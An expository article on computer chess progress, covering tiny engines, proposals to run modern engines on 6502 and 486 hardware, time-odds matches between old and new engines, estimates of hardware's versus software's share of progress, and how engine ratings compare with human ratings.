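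Neural network weights take still more memory. Stockfish's first NNUE networks were about 20 MB, more than all the memory in hammerklavier's 386. The member syzygy worked out that Stockfish 12, the first release with NNUE, could in principle run on a 486 with 32 MB or more, but that most 486s could not have run it. Disk space was not a problem, since typical disks held 40 MB or more.

Processors below the 386 are also limited in how much memory they can address. The 6502, the 8-bit processor in many home computers and chess computers of the 1980s, uses 16-bit addresses, so it can reach only 65,536 bytes at once. Designers got around this with bank switching, which swaps blocks of memory in and out of the addressable range, but each swap takes time.

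In October 2020, Thorsten Czub, a collector of chess computers, wished in hammerklavier's thread for a Stockfish that could play the old 8-bit machines. A member called Milos replied that Stockfish with NNUE plays at 2400 after a one-ply search of 500 to 1,000 nodes, about 500 points above the best of those machines, and that a 6502 could surely search more nodes than that per move. Martin Sedlak, who writes engines, asked how a chip with a 16-bit address space and three 8-bit registers would handle 20 MB of weights. syzygy added that a 6502 has no multiplication instruction and would never reach 1,000 nodes a second.

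Srdja Matovic suggested leaving the network on a hard disk and counting nodes per move instead of per second. A 1980s disk needed several hundredths of a second for each access, and a position needs several accesses, so three minutes would be enough for a few hundred positions, close to the number Milos had in mind. The 2400 rating is harder to believe. On hippke's ladder, Stockfish 8 is rated only 1903 with 4,300 nodes, so a better evaluation would have to make up 500 points while searching a fraction as many positions.

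Nickolas Reynolds had the more practical idea of shrinking the network. Most of its weights are in the first layer, which is much larger than it needs to be. Reynolds saw no major obstacle to running something very like NNUE even on 1960s computers. When the argument resumed in 2025, Christopher Whittington, who wrote commercial chess programs in the 1980s and 1990s, disagreed. He argued in *The future of computer chess* that NNUE and continuation histories exist only because memory became plentiful. Folkert van Heusden, who had barely fit a network into 320 KB of memory, agreed with Whittington.

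### Engines of 4 and 64 kilobytes

Programmers have since made engines far smaller than 320 KB, though the size limits they work under don't all count the same things.

The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), an online tournament, holds a side event for engines of at most 4,096 bytes, less text than two pages of a book. Chessdom's *Ice4 is the strongest 4k chess engine* reports that ice4, by Mark Carlson, won the fourth edition with 43½ points from 48 games and no losses. CCRL rates it at about 3151. The CCRL blitz list (2026) rates its rival 4ku at 3059, above Crafty (2973), a full-size program developed over decades, and more than 550 points above Rebel Century (2501), a commercial engine from around 2000. All of them ran on modern processors. An engine evidently doesn't need to be large to use modern ideas.

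The program does need working memory. *Ice4* (Minus Kelvin, 2023) lists a standard build with one thread and an 8 MB hash table, 2,000 times the size of the program. The build for a TCEC event in June 2023 ran 101 threads with a 96 GB table, 25 million times the size of the program.

The 4,096-byte limit can also leave out much of the program. In *4ku*, kz04px describes a small version that contains compressed source code, which a script unpacks and compiles when the engine starts. The compiler and its libraries take up many megabytes but don't count toward the limit. In *4k.c*, Masaitis follows a stricter rule that the finished executable must fit within the limit, with no outside libraries and no compiling at launch. Replying to Deberger in *TCEC trying a new league format, allowing engines with only 4k*, Daniel Infuehr took the loophole to its extreme by proposing a programming language,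 ChessLang, in which an empty file is a complete chess engine.

FIDE and Google also limited memory in the Efficient Chess AI Challenge, launched in November 2024 on Kaggle, Google's site for programming contests. FIDE wanted programs that play well without powerful computers. ChessBase's *FIDE and Google create the Efficient Chess AI Challenge, hosted on Kaggle* (2024) gives the prize fund as $50,000, shared by the top five teams. According to the summaries in Pope's thread, each entry was limited to 64 KB in size, 5 MB of memory and one processor core. Richard Delorme, an engine author, understood the 64 KB to mean compressed source code and said that the 5 MB did not include Python or the contest's own software. Graham Laight read the time limit as ten seconds per move, while Delorme read it as ten seconds for the whole game plus a delay of a tenth of a second per move, which would allow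 an engine far less computation.

H. G. Muller, another engine author, first predicted that only conventional engines with a hand-written evaluation could win under these limits. After Delorme's explanation, Muller said the limits were generous enough for Stockfish with its old evaluation to enter once someone had compressed its source. His first prediction was probably wrong. Minifish has an NNUE evaluation and compresses to less than 64 KB. In *The future of computer chess*, Roman Zhukov posted it under the word "Winner", directly above a link to the contest's leaderboard. This suggests that Minifish won, though he didn't state it outright. The contest had many entries. CLIST's *FIDE & Google Efficient Chess AI Challenge* (2025) lists one in 985th place, and the last submissions came in February 2025.

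If Minifish also kept to the 5 MB, Reynolds was right that a neural-network engine fits into the memory of an ordinary 486. The contest could not test how many nodes a second a 486 would search with such an engine, because the entries ran on a modern core.

| | Program size | Memory while playing | Processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCEC 4k events | 4,096 bytes | outside the size rule | modern, many threads |
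| Efficient Chess AI Challenge | 64 KB | 5 MB | one modern core |
| Mephisto Nigel Short | 64 KB | 8 KB | 6502 at 5 MHz |

### The 6502 challenge

The Mephisto Nigel Short in the last row is a 1993 chess computer with a program by Ed Schröder. It stores the program in 64 KB of read-only memory (ROM) and has 8 KB of working memory. Together these exceed what its 6502 processor can address at once. It is rated 1950 on the list of the SSDF, a Swedish group that tests chess computers. The other 6502 machines that Czub listed, with programs by five different programmers or teams, are rated between 1745 and 1868.

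In October 2025, Czub challenged today's programmers in *The future of computer chess* to beat Schröder's machine on the same hardware, using any programming language. Czub reasoned that an algorithm that does not fit into 64 KB of ROM and 8 KB of working memory is "maybe not a software progress but a hardware progress".

Schröder answered that modern knowledge would add about 100 points. Four techniques were missing at the time: reductions, late move reductions, the null move and futility pruning, which skips moves near the end of a line when the side to move is too far behind for an ordinary move to help. Hash tables would not fit in 8 KB of memory, except perhaps a tiny one for the first three plies. The techniques help most in deeper searches, but the machine examined only 500 to 600 positions a second. Uri Blass thought a better evaluation would raise the gain to at least 200 points.

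Going by node counts, both guesses at first seem too low. At three minutes a move, the Mephisto examines about 100,000 positions. With that many positions per move, Stockfish 8 plays at roughly 2850 on hippke's ladder, and Houdini 3 plays at between 2300 and 2600 on Laskos's, depending on the anchor.

But a 6502 would search Stockfish's nodes far more slowly than that. The 33 MHz 386 takes about 33,000 clock cycles per node. It handles 32 bits at a time and the 6502 only eight, so a direct port would need perhaps four times as many cycles. At 5 MHz, that comes to fewer than 40 nodes a second, or some 7,000 a move, which corresponds to anywhere from 1,500 to 2,100 points on the two ladders, even with unlimited memory. Stockfish itself would therefore be about as strong as the Mephisto, and a stronger program would have to be written for the chip.

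Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helped develop the engines Rybka and Komodo, had reached a similar view years before. In *Best search algorithms for ancient hardware*, Kaufman discussed the machines of the mid-1980s, which ran at 3 to 4 MHz and searched about five plies. He was sure that a modern program would beat them at equal speed, partly through better evaluation and partly because the null move helps even at six plies. But he expected that choosing among modern ideas would work much better than porting a whole modern engine. Vincent Diepeveen, another engine author, recommended combining the search from Schröder's program of about 1991 with a modern evaluation.

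Matovic's candidate for the 6502 was PeSTO, whose evaluation consists of little more than a value for each piece on each square, with one set for the middlegame and one for the endgame. These 768 numbers fit easily into ROM, and an engine using them is rated 3116 on CCRL's blitz list when running on four processors.

A small neural network would also fit, but speed would be a problem. *Sable*, by shubhxho, describes a complete evaluation that takes up 30,512 bytes, less than half of the Mephisto's ROM. Schröder's program spends 8,000 to 10,000 clock cycles on a position. Sable's last step takes 64 multiplications, each of which would take a 6502 about 50 to 150 cycles in software, and after a quiet move the processor also has to update each of 64 running sums twice. The network alone would take most of the time that Schröder's program spends on a whole position. On Laskos's ladder, an engine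 running at half speed loses about 150 points at 100,000 nodes, so the network would have to gain more than that from better evaluation to be worth using.

The 6502 also has only a 256-byte stack, where a program normally keeps track of each ply as it searches deeper, so syzygy expected that a port's search would have to be rewritten. Playing the games is easier now, because Muller has run Usurpator, an old 6502 program, in an emulator that plays against modern engines. Blass doubted that anyone would do the work unpaid and suggested a fee equal to what Schröder had earned from the machine.

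As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a match between a new 6502 program and the Mephisto. The nearest effort dates from May 2026, when Adrian Millett asked in *A good Small C chess program* for a decent chess program that would fit into 64 KB or less. New compilers for the old chips had made Millett's simple game programs about three times as fast. Matovic had written a plain alpha-beta program for a 6502-based Atari in 2011, which searched about 10 nodes a second, one-fiftieth of the Mephisto's speed, but had since lost the source code. Millett's program, NCHESS, takes up 16 KB and runs on a Commodore 64. Millett calls it a beta version that "isn't strong compared to most modern programs".

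## Matches between old and new engines at unequal speeds

Testers can also use time odds to compare old and new software without an old computer. Both engines run on the same modern PC, and the ratio of their thinking times when they score equally is how many times more computing power the older engine needs. Published ratios range from 6 to about 8,000, depending on the engines and on how well they have to play.

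### Christiano's two matches

Christiano's *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* gives the most careful plan for such a test. It divides progress into three factors: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. The first two are fairly easy to tell apart because anyone can look up past computer speeds and engine strengths. The third is harder to isolate.

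His two matches isolate it by measuring the saving at two levels of play:

- saving at the old level = computation the old engine has on its own machine ÷ computation the new engine needs to beat it
- saving at the new level = computation the old engine needs to match the new one ÷ computation the new engine has on its own machine

In his made-up example, the new engine wins with 1% of the old machine's computing power, a 100-fold saving. On the new machine, the old engine would need 10,000 times the computing power to compete, so the new engine's saving there is 10,000-fold. Of that, better software in the strict sense accounts for a factor of 100, and adaptation to bigger computers accounts for the other factor of 100.

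One match can't replace the two, because the amount of computation the new engine saves over the old one grows with the playing strength they are compared at. The old engine's programmers tuned it for a slow machine, so its strength levels off sooner as computation increases. Christiano expected the usual estimates of software progress to fall somewhere between his two figures, depending on the hardware used for the test.

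One reply to the post gave Stockfish as an example of adaptation. Its lead over other modern engines is larger when many processor cores are available, because its programmers have found good ways for the cores to share one hash table. That work doesn't help on a 1995 PC with a single core.

Christiano suggested using the version of Fritz that won the 1995 world computer championship as the old engine, with the machine and thinking time it had there. He suggested the Stockfish version that won TCEC's Season 20 as the new engine, also on its tournament hardware. On the old machine, he wanted to run whichever modern engine plays best on a tiny computer, even if that is not Stockfish, with no more memory than the machine had. He also asked for a third engine to check whether the results depended on how two particular engines happened to match up. He suggested comparing only consumer processors,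 where he hoped the uncertainty would be about a factor of 2.

Christiano promised at least $1,000 to anyone who ran a plausible version of the test within three months, and $10,000 for a clean, convincing and open one. Before paying the larger sum, he planned to offer smaller prizes to people who repeated the test or found faults in it. A commenter pointed him to hippke's 2020 ladder, which already covered a new engine on old hardware, and Christiano said he would probably pay $1,000 for it. The ladder did not cover an old engine on new hardware, and he also wanted the raw data and better control of memory.

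### Old engines with more time

hippke tried the missing half in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, with the Rebel 6 match that Stockfish won 1,000–0. Like Christiano, hippke would have preferred Fritz, but found that versions before 2001 could not communicate with the programs that run engine matches. Rebel's author, Ed Schröder, had converted Rebel 6 to the modern standard.

The modern PC probably gave Rebel only about twice the computation of a tournament move on a 90 MHz Pentium, the machine on which it has its published rating of 2415. Each side had 60 seconds for 40 moves plus 0.6 seconds a move, or about 2.1 seconds a move. A processor core from around 2010 runs Stockfish some 200 times as fast as the 75 MHz Pentium. If Rebel speeds up as much, 2.1 seconds on such a core equals about six minutes on the 90 MHz Pentium, compared with three minutes for a tournament move.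 Rebel also had to run through an adapter that used up some of its time, so hippke allowed it to overstep the clock by a second.

To turn the result into a ratio, hippke would have had to give Rebel more time until it scored, which would have required a better computer than the one hippke had on holiday. hippke expected one draw in 2,199 games and estimated that collecting ten draws would take 15 days of computing. The Elo formula gives three draws in a thousand games, and at that rate ten draws would take a little over two days at a minute a game.

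Other testers had more success because they started with large time odds. In *Komodo 8*, Silver (2014) says he heard two strong players, one of them a grandmaster, claim that engines had not improved in ten years except through faster hardware. He ran Komodo 8, then at the top of the CCRL list, on a 2013 smartphone against Deep Shredder 10, a 2006 engine, on a desktop PC with a quad-core Intel i7. He timed how long Komodo took to search the starting position to 20 plies on each device, and the phone was about 50 times slower.

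The engines played six games from three chosen openings, each engine taking both sides, at 15 minutes a game plus 10 seconds a move. Komodo won four and drew two. A 5–1 score corresponds to a lead of 280 rating points, but six games are too few to rule out a lead of 100 or one far above 280. CCRL rated Komodo 462 points above Deep Shredder 10 on equal hardware. A 50-fold speed handicap is 5.6 doublings, which at 70 points each reduces that lead by about 395 points, to 67. With a 67-point lead, Komodo would score 3.6 out of six on average. It did better than that in Silver's match, but the difference is well within the range of luck.

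One reader of Silver's article objected that a desktop is only eight to ten times as fast as a phone in general benchmarks, but another had timed a chess engine on a similar pair of devices and measured a factor of 41, which supports Silver's method. A third doubted that a program from 2006 could make good use of a processor from years later. This objection is more serious because Silver measured the speed ratio with Komodo, and if Shredder gained less from the new chip, its real advantage was less than 50-fold. Silver also had to enter the moves by hand and manage Komodo's clock by telling it when to play. One reader suggested running both engines on one PC and giving Komodo a fiftieth of the time, which would have avoided most of these problems.

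Roman Zhukov tested Fruit 2.1 in a match at unequal speeds. Fruit, released in June 2005, was among the best engines of its day. Zhukov posted the match in *Stockfish 11 at 120k nodes per move*, in reply to Drost (2020). Henk Drost was preparing to play Stockfish at only 18,000 nodes a move against emulated chess computers. In a trial game against a Mephisto Amsterdam, Stockfish 10 took about 15 milliseconds a move, while the Mephisto sometimes took more than four minutes. Stockfish was winning easily when the game stopped.

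Another member objected that engines are not built to stop at a fixed number of nodes, since this can interrupt a search at a bad moment. Zhukov limited the engines by time instead. The 29 April 2020 version of Stockfish, which used a hand-written evaluation, had 8 seconds a game plus 0.04 seconds a move. Fruit had 140 minutes a game plus 40 seconds a move, at least 1,000 times as much. Both ran on one core of a 2.95 GHz Intel i5, Stockfish with 8 MB of hash table and Fruit with 256 MB. The 100 games took about five days.

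Stockfish won 52, drew 37 and lost 11, which puts it 151 points ahead, give or take about 55. It searched 187,000 nodes a move on average and Fruit 275 million, a ratio of nearly 1,500. On Laskos's ladder, halving the nodes at that level lowers the rating by about 150 points, so Stockfish would probably have been level with Fruit if its time had been halved. It would then have matched Fruit with about 2,000 times less time and 3,000 times fewer nodes. This test comes close to Christiano's old-machine match, since Fruit had two and a half minutes a move, as in a tournament, on a processor only about five years newer than itself. Zhukov noted that 187,000 nodes in three minutes is about 1,000 a second, compared with about 700 a second for the program Chess 4 on a CDC 6600 mainframe in 1975.

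When the result came up again in 2025 in *The future of computer chess*, syzygy said that Fruit "got crushed", and added that its open-source release had contributed to the later progress. Whittington, who credits much of the progress to larger memories, doubted that the match measured algorithms alone. He argued that Stockfish also needs speed, because it gathers a lot of information about a position in its first milliseconds of search and uses it to guide the rest of the search. He guessed that there was some progress apart from that, "but not that much".

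The match conditions partly address his point. Stockfish won with only a tenth of a second per move and an 8 MB hash table. Its other tables took up a few more megabytes, which any PC from 2005 could spare.

The most recent of these matches used a somewhat later engine as the old one. In April 2026, Kovaci matched Stockfish 18 against Houdini 6.03, a 2017 engine with a hand-written evaluation, and reported the results in *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre*. Houdini had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move, and Stockfish had 9 seconds plus 0.1 seconds a move. In 100 games on one core, Stockfish won 41, drew 49 and lost 10. Kovaci concluded that thinking time no longer mattered. Uri Blass replied that Houdini would probably win if its time were increased another hundredfold.

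Kovaci then gave Houdini the same 100:1 advantage against twenty modern engines. After 320 of 1,000 planned games, Houdini had 159 points, or 49.6%. It scored only 37.5% against Stockfish 17 and 66% against Motor, one of the weaker engines. The individual scores are rough because Houdini had played each opponent only 16 times, but the total is fairly reliable. By this measure, nine years of software progress are equivalent to a speedup of about 100 times for an average engine in that field, and more for Stockfish.

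Houdini may also have been an easier opponent for Stockfish because the two are related. Martin Sedlak pointed out in the same thread that Houdini 6 derives from Stockfish, as its leaked source code showed, and Kovaci did not dispute it. Engines often exploit the weaknesses of engines they share code with more reliably than those of unrelated engines.

| Old engine | New engine | Extra time for the old engine | Games | Score of the new engine |
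|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Shredder 10 (2006) | Komodo 8 (2014) | about 50 times, through faster hardware | 6 | 83% |
| Fruit 2.1 (2005) | Stockfish, April 2020 | about 1,000 times | 100 | 70.5% |
| Houdini 6.03 (2017) | Stockfish 18 (2026) | 100 times | 100 | 65.5% |
| Houdini 6.03 (2017) | twenty modern engines | 100 times | 320 | 50.4% |

### The ratio grows with the level of play

Rating lists might seem to make such matches unnecessary. If a doubling of time is worth a fixed number of points, then

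time ratio = 2^(rating gap ÷ points per doubling)

In November 2025 a TalkChess member ran a game between Stockfish 1.9.1, released around 2010, and Stockfish 17.1. The old engine had two hours and the new one had one minute, both on 12 threads. The new engine won in 80 moves. CCRL rates the two 496 points apart on four cores. Another member calculated from the formula that the old engine would need 18 times as much time to play evenly if each doubling is worth 120 points, and 256 times as much if it is worth 62. The game's ratio of 120:1 lies between these, so the predicted winner depends on the value assumed for a doubling.

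A single game can't reliably show how two engines compare, because a search spread over several threads does not run the same way twice. In one game, Stockfish 1.9.1 made a bad pawn move on move 28. When its owner ran the position again, it found a better move after three and a half minutes. In someone else's run on six threads, it stuck with the bad move for more than 50 minutes and about 45 billion nodes. The old engine might therefore have played the better move if the game had been replayed.

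By early 2026 John Kominek had a much larger set of results. In *tests of stockfish1.9.1 against new stockfish with a single core*, Kominek first played Stockfish 17.1 with a fixed search depth against itself with a fixed number of nodes, in matches of 648 games. A 10-ply search was as strong as a search of 8,192 nodes, and a 12-ply search was 34 points weaker than one of 32,768 nodes. Kominek then looked up how many nodes a move Stockfish 1.9.1 needed to be equally strong, which was about 4 million for the 10-ply search and about 256 million for the 12-ply search.

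The old engine needs about 500 times as many nodes as the new one in the first pair and about 8,000 times as many in the second. When the new engine gets four times as many nodes, the old one needs 64 (4³) times as many to keep up, so its node count has to grow with roughly the cube of the new engine's. The exponent is approximate because it rests on only two pairs and on curves that Kominek had partly estimated.

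Another comparison in the same data supports this. In *new stockfish with 10n nodes per move against stockfish1.9.1*, Blass proposed matches in which the new engine gets 10*n* nodes and the old one 10*n*². For *n* = 1,000, that is 10,000 nodes against 10 million, and Kominek projected an even match. As *n* grows, the projection shifts steadily in favour of Stockfish 17.1. The old engine therefore falls behind even when its budget grows as the square of the new one's, as one would expect if it needs the cube.

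These ratios are in nodes, and Stockfish 17.1 takes longer to search each node than earlier versions did, because its neural network takes time to run. In one measurement that Zhukov quoted, it searched 35% as many nodes a second as Stockfish 6. If Stockfish 1.9.1 runs about as fast as Stockfish 6, the ratios in time are closer to 180 and 2,900, which still differ by a factor of 16.

Christiano's favourite case is at the low end. It uses hippke's matches between Fritz, the 1995 champion, and Stockfish 8, which Christiano picked over a version with a neural network to limit the influence of development compute. From graphs of the results, he estimated that modern software would have won the 1995 championship with about 50 times less computation than the winner used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a factor of 1,000. He concluded that software had been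 several times less important than hardware, although investment in software had grown much faster. He added that Deep Blue would make the ratio "much more extreme" because its software used so much more computing power.

A 50-fold saving from software is 5.6 doublings, and a 1,000-fold gain from hardware is about 10. By this count, software contributed at most a little over a third of the progress.

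The saving since Fruit is about 2,000-fold, against 50-fold since Fritz, even though Fruit is ten years newer. Differences between the engines explain some of this, but the level of play probably explains more. A champion on a 1995 PC searched far fewer nodes than Fruit's 275 million a move, so Stockfish had to reach a much lower level to match that champion. Christiano made the same point about his own figures. If progress is judged by how much it helped to reach the 2015 level of play, software contributed far more than hardware, because nobody can scale the old engines up that far.

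### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

hippke also carried out a smaller version of Christiano's design, with two versions of one engine. Stockfish 3 came out in 2013 and Stockfish 13 in 2021. For hardware, hippke took a good processor under $1,000 from each year: the Intel i7-4770K, on which Stockfish searches 10 million nodes a second, and the AMD 5950X, on which it searches 78 million. Hardware therefore grew by a factor of 8, or three doublings.

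hippke then varied the time odds between the two versions. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much time to match Stockfish 13, with an uncertainty of 30 to 35. With 8 times as much time, the equivalent of the newer processor, it gained 189 points. All games lasted 30 seconds or less. hippke strongly assumed that the result would hold for longer games, but Kominek's results suggest that Stockfish 3 would need more than 32 times as much time there. The sample command in hippke's post would also not reproduce the test, since it gives the extra time to the newer engine.

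The engines played without opening books or endgame tables and did not think during the opponent's turn. hippke estimates that endgame tables add about 50 points, the size of the hash table a few points, and opening books little. Thinking during the opponent's turn has the same effect as a 30% longer time control. None of these would change the ratio much.

To work out hardware's share of the progress, hippke divided the 189 points by the rating gap between the two versions. The gap is 379 points in CCRL's ratings, which gives 50%, and 631 points in the Stockfish developers' own tests, which gives 30%. hippke concluded that hardware explains 30 to 50% of the progress and software the rest.

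The gap of 379 or 631 points does not include the effect of better hardware, because CCRL adjusts thinking times to cancel out the difference between its testers' computers. In *Stockfish 1.9 64-bit 1CPU Gauntlets (CCRL 40/40)*, for example, Huerga set the time control to 40 moves in 23 minutes on a 3.07 GHz Core i7 to meet the list's standard, with one core and the same hash setting for every engine. A version from 2013 and one from 2021 therefore get about the same amount of computation.

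The developers' tests are also on equal terms. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, the regression tests of August 2020 matched new versions of Stockfish against an old one in 40,000 games, all at a minute a game plus 0.6 seconds a move. Laskos used the developers' time control for his own comparison in *SF Progression since Fishtest inception*. The site Next Chess Move plays each development build against Stockfish 7 in 20,000 games, divided among several machines whose speeds differ by less than 2%. For one build, the machines' separate estimates ranged from 282 to 290 points below Stockfish 7.

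The 379 points on CCRL's scale and the 631 points on the developers' scale measure software progress alone. Adding the 189 points from hardware gives totals of 568 and 820 points, of which hardware contributes 33% and 23% respectively.

hippke had added the gains correctly a little earlier, in a reply to Christiano. There the estimate was 700 points from software over eight years and 375 from hardware, which hippke rounded to 70% and 30% (at first the wrong way round, until Christiano asked). That estimate has another problem. hippke put the growth of computing power over those years at a factor of 400, but at 70 points a doubling, 375 points correspond to a factor of 41. A factor of 400 would be worth 605 points, and hippke's later measurement was a factor of only 8.

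### Why the share keeps changing

The difference between 23% and 33% comes from the choice of opponents. The developers' tests give a gap two thirds larger than CCRL's, which hippke attributed to self-play inflation, a problem that also affected the ladders. A new Stockfish shares most of its code and playing style with the old one, and its developers kept each change because it beat the previous version. The same changes gain less against engines with other strengths and weaknesses. The two scales also differ in other ways. According to the Stockfish project's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a rating depends on the time control, the opening book and the pool of opponents, so differences in these may account for some of the extra 252 points.

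Hardware's share of the progress also depends on the unit. Stockfish 3 needs 32 times the computation, or five doublings, to make up for the software improvements it lacks, and hardware improved by three doublings. Measured in doublings, hardware's share is three out of eight, or 38%. This estimate comes from matches between the two engines, so it doesn't use rating lists.

The 38% can also be used to check the rating gaps. Five doublings brought Stockfish 3 level with Stockfish 13, and the first three were worth 189 points, or 63 each. Later doublings are usually worth less than earlier ones, so the last two probably added no more than 126. The gap between the versions in hippke's own games was therefore probably at most about 315 points, smaller than the gap on either rating list. With a gap of 315, hardware's share is 189 of 504 points, again 38%, because that gap assumes every doubling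 is worth the same.

Hardware's share also depends on how cores are counted. The 5950X searches about eight times as many nodes as the i7-4770K, but it has 16 cores to the older chip's four, so each core is only about twice as fast. On a single core, as in one of CCRL's lists, hardware contributes one doubling against software's five, a share of 17%. This understates hardware's contribution because it ignores the extra cores. Counting every core at full value overstates it, because an engine that splits its search among many cores wastes some of the work. Eight times the nodes from a bigger chip therefore add less playing strength than the eight times longer thinking that hippke used to imitate them.

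| Way of counting | Hardware | Software | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| hippke's division, CCRL gap | 189 points | the rest of 379 | 50% |
| hippke's division, developers' gap | 189 points | the rest of 631 | 30% |
| Gains added, CCRL gap | 189 points | 379 points | 33% |
| Gains added, developers' gap | 189 points | 631 points | 23% |
| Doublings of computation, whole processor | 3 | 5 | 38% |
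| Doublings of computation, one core | about 1 | 5 | 17% |

Hardware's share of the progress also depends on the order in which the gains are added. Stockfish 3 gains 189 points from the faster machine, and this figure can be added to a software gap measured on the new machine. CCRL's reference computer, however, is the i7-4770K, which is hippke's old machine. Its software gap should be added to Stockfish 13's gain from the faster machine, which nobody in these tests measured. Suppose that gain is only 100 points, since stronger engines draw more and gain less. Total progress is then 479 points in either order, but hardware gets credit for 189 of them (39%) if the computer is upgraded first and 100 (21%) if the engine is.

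In this example the software gap shrinks from 379 points on the old machine to 290 on the new one. This is consistent with Christiano's expectation that new software would help more on bigger computers, because he measured the gain in computation rather than points. As both engines approach their limits, extra time gains the old engine so few points that it can need more doublings to close a smaller gap.

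Kominek's ratios show that hardware's share of progress can depend on the level of play, even with the same two engines and the same computers. Stockfish 1.9.1 and 17.1 are about 14 years apart. If hardware improved at the rate hippke found, three doublings in eight years, it gained a little over five doublings in that time. Software gained 7.5 doublings at the lower level of play and 11.5 at the higher, after allowing for the slower nodes. Hardware's share is therefore 41% at the lower level and 31% at the higher.

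The Stockfish project now reports its progress in analysis speed as well as in Elo points. In its announcement of Stockfish 17, it reports a gain of up to 46 points over version 16 and estimates that users upgrading from version 14 can analyse games at least 6 times faster at about the same quality. A sixfold speedup is 2.6 doublings in three years. The project also measured a gain of up to 46 points for Stockfish 18 over version 17, with a speedup that depends on the depth of analysis.

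A reader of Christiano's Fritz figures suggested a simple formula for the trend. Let strength grow as log(log(computation)) from hardware, because each doubling is worth less than the one before, and steadily with time *t* from software. If computation grows exponentially, then log(computation) is proportional to *t*, and with convenient units

strength = log *t* + *t*, so progress per year = 1/*t* + 1

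Hardware contributes progress at a rate of 1/*t* and software at a rate of 1, so hardware's share of current progress is 1/(1 + *t*). That share is above half when *t* is less than 1, half at *t* = 1, and a fifth at *t* = 4. The reader made up the formula to fit a graph by eye, and it assumes that software improves at a constant rate. But it explains how one tester comparing engines of the 1980s and another comparing engines of the 2010s can get opposite answers without either making a mistake.

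## Whether engine ratings can be compared with Kasparov's

The claim that a 486 could have matched Kasparov requires comparing engines with people, but the ratios and shares so far compare engines only with other engines. *Measuring hardware overhang* took its ratings from engine lists and treated 2850 there as equal to Kasparov's 2850, which he earned against human players. If the two scales differ by 200 points at that level, Stockfish needs one and a half to two more or fewer doublings of nodes to match him, and the date when a computer could have done so moves by two or three years.

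### Two pools of players

The rating formula uses only the differences between players' ratings, so the ratings of a group who mostly play one another can drift up or down together without changing the predicted results of their games. People and engines form two such groups. According to *Giraffe* (2015), a paper on a chess engine that taught itself to evaluate positions, there are too few games between computers and people with official ratings to relate the two scales accurately. Regan estimates that notable matches under standard tournament conditions produced a few hundred games at most over forty years, with no more than a dozen for any major version of a machine. The US Chess Federation calls a human player's rating provisional if it is based on 25 games or fewer.

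Writers compare engine and human ratings directly anyway. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates superhuman chess to 2006 because Rybka 1.2 was then rated 2902 on the Swedish SSDF list, above Kasparov's peak of 2851. Deep Fritz beat Kramnik the same year, so the comparison may be roughly right at that point.

Games on the chess site Lichess show the drift directly. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) reports that its largest chess-playing neural network played 228 games there against bots and 174 against people, and that its rating among people was significantly higher. The paper describes bots and humans on the site as two somewhat miscalibrated pools.

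The rating gap between two engines may also shrink when both play people. In Blass's 2020 thread on the oldest hardware for grandmaster strength, a member called Ovyron suggested that an engine rated 3400 might be worth only 3040 against humans, and pointed out that nobody had really tested this. Kai Laskos thought that, near the top of human chess, the gap between two engines could be almost twice as large when they play each other as when they play people. One likely reason is that a deeper search finds nearly everything a shallower search by the same engine finds, and more, while a human misses much of what either finds.

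If engine and human ratings agree at 2700, and rating gaps between engines shrink by half when they play people, an engine listed at 2400 would perform at 2550 against people, and one listed at 2850 would perform at 2775. An engine would need a listed rating of 3000 to match Kasparov at about 2850. A slowed engine would therefore do better against ordinary grandmasters than the engine ladders suggest, and worse against the world champion.

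Larry Kaufman and Robert Hyatt disagreed about where the engine and human rating scales match. Kaufman used the serious matches and tournaments that engines played against people around 2000. Engines that performed at about 2700 in those events have somewhat lower ratings on the CCRL list, although CCRL runs them on far faster machines. He concluded that an engine rated 2700 or 2800 by CCRL would be the favourite against a person with the same rating, probably by 200 points or more. Hyatt, who wrote Crafty, suspected the reverse, arguing that the top programs push up their ratings by beating weaker programs. He recalled that the SSDF had to lower its whole list from time to time.

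Human ratings can also drift. Kaufman, replying to Petersen (2025) in *so what is a fair GM handicap vs Rybka?*, said that according to studies of playing accuracy, a 2700 player today is about as good as a 2800 player was twenty years earlier. If so, an engine calibrated on matches from 2002 would be rated about 100 points too high relative to today's players. Kasparov's 1997 rating needs no such correction because it is on the older scale.

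### The dispute over Stockfish 11

These disagreements peaked on TalkChess in January 2020, when Henk Drost claimed that Stockfish would play like a grandmaster at 100 nodes a second. Others had argued for a 2700 rating at 2,000 nodes a second. Hyatt called that "a wild exaggeration of reality". He wrote that many programs of the 1970s and 1980s had searched 5,000 nodes a second without reaching grandmaster strength. He thought 500,000 nodes a second might be enough. Modern engines skip many moves on a guess, and Hyatt believed they need an exceptionally deep search to make up for the mistakes this causes.

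His comparison with the 1980s is weak, because modern engines search more than twice as deep as the old programs did with the same number of nodes. The worry about pruning is better founded and needed testing.

Alayan Feh, another member, ran such a match. Stockfish 11 searched 120,000 nodes a move against Gaviota 1.0, which CCRL rated 2861 on one core. Gaviota had 400 seconds for 40 moves, about 150 times as much time as Stockfish used. Stockfish won 72 games, lost 54 and drew 74, a lead of 31 Elo points, plus or minus 38. To save time, Feh had cut both engines to a third of the intended thinking time, and guessed that this weakened Gaviota by 150 to 200 points and Stockfish by about 300.

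Feh then measured directly how much strength Stockfish loses when it searches fewer nodes. In 1,000 games against a copy searching 360,000 nodes a move, the version searching 120,000 won 37, drew 320 and lost 643, which puts it 244 points behind, plus or minus 19. Tripling the nodes is about 1.6 doublings, so the gain averaged 154 points per doubling, slightly more than the about 135 that Laskos had found for Houdini 3 in the same range.

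These figures give an estimate of the strength that Hyatt disputed, since 360,000 nodes a move is 2,000 a second for three minutes. Gaviota at a third of its time rates between 2661 and 2711. Adding 31 and then 244 puts Stockfish at roughly 2940 to 2990 on CCRL's scale. If the 244 points shrink by half against people, as Laskos's remark would allow, the estimate falls to 2810 to 2860. These estimates may be low, since Feh guessed that an engine free to manage its own time would play about 100 points better at very fast speeds than one with a fixed number of nodes per move. But no humans played in these games, and Hyatt's question about how CCRL's 2861 relates to FIDE ratings applies to all of these numbers.

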